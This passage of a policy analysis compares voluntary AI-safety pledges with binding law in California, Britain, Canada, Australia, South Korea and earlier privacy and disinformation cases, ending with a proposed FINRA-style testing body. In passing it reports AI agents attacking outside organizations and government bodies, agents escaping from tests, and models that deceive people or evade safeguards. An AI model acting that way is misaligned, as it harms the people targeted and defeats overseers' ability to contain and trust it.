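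On November 12, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law to halt the development of new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so private groups have to sue under another law. The complaint opens mainly with companies' warnings, such as Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly. Companies therefore run a legal risk when they admit danger and when they promise safety, and their lawyers may advise them to do less of both.

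Most of the promises in these cases are statements companies made about their own products. The joint pledges are less useful to a plaintiff because they are vaguer and few customers have read them. Signing the Seoul commitments may matter more indirectly, if it leads a company to publish a detailed framework that a prosecutor can later compare with what the company did.

### Would the laws have passed anyway?

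In Europe, the binding duties would almost certainly have existed without the pledges. The European Parliament voted for duties on developers of general-purpose models in June 2023, a month before the first White House commitments. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, but the duties survived. EU governments gave the AI Act its final approval on May 21, 2024, the same day companies announced the Seoul commitments. At most, those commitments influenced how the code's drafters specified the details of duties that legislators had already settled.

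It is less clear whether California's law was built on company promises. California Legislature documents list the advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the sponsors of SB 53. These groups wanted a law regardless of what companies promised. Legislators had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. When Wiener introduced that bill, three months before the Seoul summit, it already required developers to write and follow a safety protocol. The summit's joint pledge therefore can't have been the source of that idea, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies may have been.

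Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, so the pledges mattered to SB 53 mainly if they helped persuade him to sign it. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report in June 2025 emphasized transparency. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines the following month, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report may have encouraged him to do so. By then, most leading developers had published frameworks, and Anthropic would soon endorse the bill. A governor worried about driving companies away could see that SB 53 would require little they weren't already doing.

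The pledges probably affected what SB 53 contained, and how easily Newsom could sign it, more than whether California would keep trying to regulate frontier models. Companies' existing practices may have made a modest law possible after a strict one had failed, or they may have given Newsom a modest law to sign when another year of pressure could have produced a stricter one. The 2024 veto makes the first possibility more likely, because Newsom rejected the strict law even though he had no modest alternative to sign.

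### A standard that companies write themselves

Putting a shallow standard into law could still make it permanent, as happened with OSHA's chemical limits. SB 53 reduces that risk by requiring each company to have a framework that covers ten topics while letting the company decide the details, which can change as models do. California's technology department must also recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, although legislators would have to adopt them.

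That flexibility can weaken the law, because a company that expects to break its framework can loosen it first. The company must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days after a material change, but SB 53 doesn't require the justification to be good. The change that Anthropic made to its security standard eight days before first applying it would apparently still be legal.

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to write weaker or vaguer ones. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026). Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by letting a regulator reject frameworks that are too vague to enforce, a power SB 53 doesn't provide.

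The evidence is better that the first law limited later ones. The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut some models down. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Three months later, Hochul used it as the model for weakening a bill that New York's legislature had already passed. She might have vetoed the original bill if California had done nothing, but SB 53 gave her a respectable alternative to both a veto and a strict rule. The law also bars California cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

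Companies have kept changing their promises, however, and on outside audits those promises now go further than California's law. According to LegiPlex's summary, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits by independent third parties. The final version only requires companies to describe how they use third parties. A year later, six companies promised in the White House accord to have an external auditor or evaluator assess their controls. If Wiener's successors try to restore the audit requirement, those companies will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical, though they could still object to letting the state choose the auditor or publish the results.

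## When law followed a pledge and when it did not

Like California, Britain, Canada and Australia planned to put company promises into law. Each of the three announced binding rules, but none has enacted them. South Korea passed an AI law seven months after co-hosting the summit that produced the Seoul commitments. Two older cases, privacy on American websites and disinformation on European platforms, began similarly but had different outcomes.

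### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Conservative government, which said it would not rush to regulate, obtained two of the earliest AI pledges, one at Bletchley on access to models and one at Seoul on safety frameworks. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. It won the July 2024 election and included the plan in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's program for Parliament.

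Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said that voluntary codes already covered frontier AI and that the government would "put it on a statutory footing", as PoliticsHome later quoted him. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the bill would have made companies give their models to the government's AI Security Institute for testing. Companies had agreed to much the same thing at Bletchley, so those keeping their word had little to lose from the bill.

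The bill never appeared. Early in 2025 the government put it off until the summer, which Computing attributed to fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. Tech Monitor added that ministers did not want to deter AI companies from expanding in Britain. The government then folded the plan into a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies were fighting over. In July 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported that Kyle had postponed the larger bill to the next session of Parliament, which the firm expected to open in May 2026. These reports attribute the delays to trade, investment and copyright, rather than to confidence in the companies' promises.

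By March 2026 the government seemed less interested in having a bill. The AI minister said that the institute needed no more legal powers and that the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). The claim about speed was hard to believe, because twenty months had passed since the King's Speech without a bill.

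That summer, AI agents from American labs began attacking outside organizations. In September a Labour member of Parliament, Alex Sobel, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" and argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids it to train.

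Narayan's position shifted within days. On October 12, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He said the government might strengthen a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords, for example by having organizations report near misses. Later that month the government proposed a clause for the bill that went much further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, Britain may get much of the law Labour promised in 2024 through the cybersecurity bill.

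The institute still depends on goodwill. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a release or demand incident reports. It also pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

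On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He worried that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that, according to *The Guardian*, officials feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

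That second fear is the most direct sign in these cases of a pledge hindering a law. Suppose a testing law is worth 100 to Britain if companies comply, and the access they now give voluntarily is worth 40. If companies respond to the law by withdrawing that access, Britain loses the 40. The government should then legislate only if it thinks companies are more than 40 percent likely to comply. With no voluntary access to lose, a much smaller chance of compliance would be enough. An official who is alarmed about AI and distrusts the companies can therefore still decide against a law because the existing arrangement is useful. The survey experiments on pledges would not detect this, because they measure whether people think a law is needed.

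The risk of losing access is serious enough that ministers have worked to prevent it. Narayan's statement describes weeks of talks with the labs and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

But Reynolds was also talking about the models British businesses use, which companies could threaten to withhold whether or not they had made a pledge. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers have kept selling in the European Union under the AI Act, though they have released some products there later than elsewhere. As a smaller market, Britain has less leverage, and Reynolds said no single country could pass such a law on its own. The prime minister,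 Andy Burnham, wants a deal on AI among the G20 countries in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A deal could solve the leverage problem, but the prospect of one could also give Britain a reason to wait another year before legislating.

### Canada and Australia

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, fifteen months before the voluntary code that was supposed to lead to it. The act was part of a larger bill that would also have rewritten privacy law, and a committee was still working through that bill when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Critics from several sides disliked the AI act because it left most of the important rules for the government to write later.

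The code was also too narrow to reassure an attentive legislator, since OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among its first signers. Tobi Lütke, who runs the Canadian company Shopify, publicly refused to support it and said the country needed more builders, not more referees. His argument is about competition for investment, and it applies even more to laws than to codes.

After the April 2025 election, Canada's new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and he declined to revive the old bill as it stood. Canada was then in a trade dispute with the United States, and that June it dropped a tax on large technology companies to keep negotiations going. Having just given up the tax under American pressure, the government was unlikely to be eager for an AI law that American companies disliked. Canada's latest step, endorsing the Paris Call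 in November 2026, was also voluntary and came more than three years after its own code.

Australia planned a move from voluntary to binding rules. On September 5, 2024, the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing models and keeping records. On the same day, it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Nine of the ten were essentially the same as the voluntary ones, so a company that followed the voluntary standard would have been nearly ready for the law.

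The plan for mandatory guardrails lasted fifteen months. The governing Labor Party won the election of May 2025 but replaced the minister responsible. In August the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2025 left the guardrails out and relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. By October 2026, Breese was reporting attacks by AI agents on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. An incident of this kind could revive the guardrails.

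Australia is a useful comparison because no company had signed its standard, so legislators had no promises to rely on. Officials still dropped the mandatory rules, and concern about productivity and investment was apparently enough reason to do so. The Canadian code may still have contributed to the outcome in Canada, but Australia shows that a similar government, under similar pressure in the same year, could abandon an AI law without a pledge. The comparison is imperfect because some developers active in Australia had signed the Seoul commitments.

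### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on December 26, 2024. The vote came three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly declared martial law and less than two weeks after the Assembly impeached him. The act took effect on January 22, 2026.

The act requires developers of the largest models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, to identify and reduce risks over the model's whole life and to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and extra care with "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical devices. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, compared with $1 million under California's SB 53. The science ministry also said it would impose no fines for at least the first year, so companies have had little to fear from the act in 2026.

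The duties for large models resemble the Seoul commitments, but those commitments can't have started the process, because a subcommittee of the Assembly had already approved an AI bill in February 2023, fifteen months before the summit. That bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024, and the new Assembly combined 19 later proposals. Much of the act promotes the industry, with support for data centers, research and startups, which helps explain why both main parties voted for it during a constitutional crisis. The summit may have influenced the safety provisions, or made it awkward for the host country to have no law, but legislators probably voted for the act because of its industrial policy.

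### Website privacy and disinformation

In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed about 1,400 websites and found that only 14 percent of commercial sites included any information about how they used personal data. The agency told Congress that it would recommend legislation if the industry didn't regulate itself effectively. Companies formed the Online Privacy Alliance and paid for seal programs that certified sites' privacy policies.

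Two years later, 88 percent of sites had some privacy disclosure. But only 20 percent even partly followed all four principles the FTC considered basic (notice, choice, access and security), and 8 percent displayed a seal. In May 2000 the commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. After George W. Bush won the presidency, his new FTC chairman said in October 2001 that it was too soon for general privacy legislation. By then the dot-com crash had weakened the industry and the September 11 attacks had changed Congress's priorities.

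Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in 1998, but no general federal law followed. Some of the self-regulation faded along with the threat of regulation. The Network Advertising Initiative, which online advertisers set up while regulators were pressing them, shrank from about a dozen members to two within a few years. The ossification argument predicts this timing. The timing also suggests that the pledges weakened as the threat faded, rather than causing it to fade, because the 2000 election, the dot-com crash and the September 11 attacks are enough to explain the loss of interest in regulation.

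The European Commission made a similar threat in April 2018. It asked online platforms to write a code against disinformation and said it might regulate if the results were poor. Facebook, Google and Twitter signed that autumn. In September 2020 the Commission published an assessment of the code's first year and criticized its lack of common definitions and ways to measure progress. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act that December, and the EU adopted it in 2022.

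Companies and other groups signed a stronger code in June 2022, and in July 2025 it became a code of conduct under the act. Signing is still voluntary, but very large platforms now have to reduce the risks they pose to public debate. Regulators can consider the code when judging whether a platform has done so, and independent auditors check the commitments each year. A platform that breaks the act can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide revenue.

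Some companies became more careful about what they promised as the EU's disinformation code gained legal weight, much as Meta did with the EU's AI code. Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube. The EU would very probably have passed some version of the Digital Services Act without the disinformation code, because the act also deals with illegal goods, hate speech and advertising.

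### Comparing the six

| Case | Credible threat at signing | Date for review | Regulator in charge | Near-complete membership | Law that followed | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Partly; the opposition favored a law | Safety frameworks due February 2025 | No; a testing body without powers | Most leading Western developers | None so far | US pressure, investment, copyright |
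| Canada | Yes; a bill in Parliament | None | No | No | Bill died | Prorogation, election, trade dispute |
| Australia | Yes; a detailed proposal | None | No | No signers | Guardrails dropped | Productivity, investment, new minister |
| South Korea | Yes; a bill past its first committee stage | Safety frameworks due February 2025 | Not for the pledge | Most leading Western developers, plus Naver and Samsung | AI Basic Act, 2024 | Older bills, industrial policy |
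| US privacy | Yes; the FTC's warning | FTC surveys | FTC, for deception only | No | No general law | Election, dot-com crash, September 11 |
| EU disinformation | Yes; the Commission's warning | After one year | Commission, without penalties at first | Most large platforms | Digital Services Act, 2022 | Concern about illegal content and elections |

Britain and South Korea are the most informative pair, because they co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments. South Korea passed a law that year and Britain still hasn't, but the text, signers and deadline were identical, so the design of the pledge doesn't explain the difference. South Korea had a bill that both parties wanted and that included money for domestic companies, while Britain had a promise in a King's Speech and an institute that depends on American firms.

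The threat of a law, shown in the first column, also explains less than one might expect. All six cases had some such threat, and four of them ended without a law. If every threat that fails is counted as empty, the claim that credible threats lead to laws becomes impossible to refute. In September 2023 a reasonable observer would have called Canada's threat credible, since the government had introduced the bill and was trying to strengthen it.

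The cases seem to differ in whether the people who made the threat could still carry it out two or three years later. The European Commission wrote the warning, ran the review and had the power to propose the law itself. The FTC wrote a warning and ran surveys, but it had to ask Congress for a law, and a new chairman withdrew the request. Canada's and Australia's ministers lost their posts or their bills after an election. South Korea's bill had broad enough support to survive the fall of a president.

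Six cases can't establish this. People already discuss these cases, so their outcomes were probably unusually clear. The cases also differ in many ways. An irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each case has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes, so someone who considers ten such features has about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases aren't independent either, since Britain, Canada and Australia all faced the same American administration and competed for the same investment. If those three count as one case, the chance of a perfect match among ten features rises to 48 percent. The comparison is better at ruling out simple explanations, such as the idea that a well-designed pledge is enough, than at proving a new one.

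### What a threat of law does to a promise

That first column reflects what political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy", the idea that companies regulate themselves well when the state is ready to regulate them. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert tested this idea in a 2008 article on voluntary agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies to regulate themselves, as the formal models of forestalling predict, and that pressure from campaign groups also mattered.

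In 2010, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published a study of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or if they had poor records.

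These findings are compatible because they concern different stages. A threat can get a company to sign a pledge. Once the threat passes, a company that signed to avoid punishment has less reason to do the work, but monitoring still gives it one. For AI, this suggests that a government with a weak threat might do more good by getting inspectors into the labs than by issuing another warning. Britain's institute is the closest thing to such an inspectorate, but companies can refuse to let it in, which they could not do to Clean Air Act inspectors.

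Neither study measures whether a law eventually follows. If a strong threat of legislation produces good self-regulation, legislators may reasonably decide that they no longer need the law, so a pledge can both work and displace the law. That outcome will satisfy people who want safe conduct by any route, but not those who think only a law will last. The shrinking of the advertisers' privacy program is some evidence for the second view.

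### Writing the law into the pledge

Several proposals try to keep a pledge from lasting longer than the threat that prompted it. The simplest is an expiry date. If a pledge ends after two years, companies have to renew it publicly or let it lapse, and legislators have a set date to review whether it worked. But expiry alone may only leave a gap, because a company loses nothing by letting its pledge lapse if the legislature is deadlocked.

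In a better version, the legislature passes the strict rule first and suspends it for as long as the voluntary effort meets a target. Germany did this in 1991, when it spared companies a compulsory deposit on cans and disposable bottles as long as refillable containers kept at least 72 percent of the drinks market. The share fell below 72 percent in 1997, and the deposit took effect in January 2003, after repeated measurements and lawsuits. Even an automatic trigger took more than five years to work, though it survived two federal elections and a change of government.

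Speed matters because firms give less weight to distant costs. In the earlier example based on Glachant's model, firms would deliver about 31 out of 100 if they expected a law four years after breaking a promise, and about 42 if they expected it after six months. The hard part for AI is choosing the target. Germany could count bottles, but there is no agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe enough. The trigger could instead be something anyone can observe, such as whether every signer has published an outside evaluation before each release.

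A stated path to codification is weaker, because it leaves the legislature free to do nothing. Kyle and Canadian officials stated such a path, and Australia published one for each guardrail. All three governments later reconsidered. A path is still worth having if it names who will draft the law and by when, because people can then see when a government is reconsidering. It may also weaken a company's later objection that a rule came as a surprise.

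Public reporting makes a review possible, but it can easily measure the wrong thing, as it did in the privacy case. The share of websites with a privacy disclosure rose from 14 to 88 percent in two years, but when the FTC checked what the sites actually did, it found less progress than that figure suggested. An AI pledge that requires each company to publish a safety framework could likewise show high compliance while little changes inside the labs. Legislators would learn more from reports that covered refusals and failures, such as how many models a company held back, how often an evaluator didn't get the access it asked for, and how many agents escaped from tests.

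Independent auditors can check such numbers, but they need access and income that the company doesn't control. The Digital Services Act guarantees access, but platforms pay their own auditors. In Britain, publicly funded scientists examine AI without relying on a company's money, but they still need its permission. An audit under a purely voluntary pledge can easily have both weaknesses.

### A self-regulator for frontier AI

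The most detailed proposal from inside the industry is meant to combine most of these features. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body to test frontier models. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which the body would regulate. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

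The body would choose benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed certain thresholds on them would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first the labs would voluntarily share models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and could also check whether a model deceives people or evades its safeguards. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Startups and universities with less capable models would be exempt. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted the body's power to coordinate a slowdown across the industry if dangers grew.

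This design deals with two of the problems in the table. It puts an organization in charge, and the compulsory stage would bring in developers that had refused to volunteer. It also states a path to codification, which the September accord barely does. But Hassabis gives no date for the compulsory stage. He writes that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the process is "effective and robust", but doesn't say who would decide that. If the labs have seats on the board and prefer the voluntary stage, they have a reason to keep finding that the tests aren't ready. A statute could reverse that incentive by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the government found them defective.

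FINRA's own history suggests that making membership compulsory can take decades. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register as self-regulators, and FINRA's predecessor registered the next year. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public until 1983. Before that, members could give one another discounts that they denied to outsiders, so most brokers had a strong commercial reason to join. Hassabis offers labs "significant prestige", which seems a weaker incentive. The law also backed the brokers' association from the beginning, and a public regulator could overrule it.

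An AI body might need that kind of law sooner than Hassabis suggests. If rival companies agree among themselves to slow down, they could violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from restricting output together. A slowdown under a statute and a public supervisor would carry much less legal risk. A voluntary body would therefore find the slowdown, the most ambitious part of the proposal, the hardest to deliver.

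Dependence on industry funding is another weakness. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money, because testing needs expensive computing power and highly paid experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the problem by giving public representatives more seats than industry ones, though critics worry that the public members can gradually adopt the industry's view. During the voluntary stage, an AI lab would have more leverage than any broker, because it could threaten to withdraw both its money and its models.

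The council's experts, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, would split the work into three parts. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies could fund the shared testing equipment, and the evaluators would be separate from both. This addresses the conflict of interest well, but it doesn't secure access to the models, which the experts say companies now grant release by release, at their own discretion. They also warn that the science of testing is unsettled, that allies may not accept an American industry-funded body as a judge, and that spies would target any organization with early access to every leading model.

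Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on July 20 that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, with input from industry. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Under the accord that companies signed in September, each company hires its own auditor.
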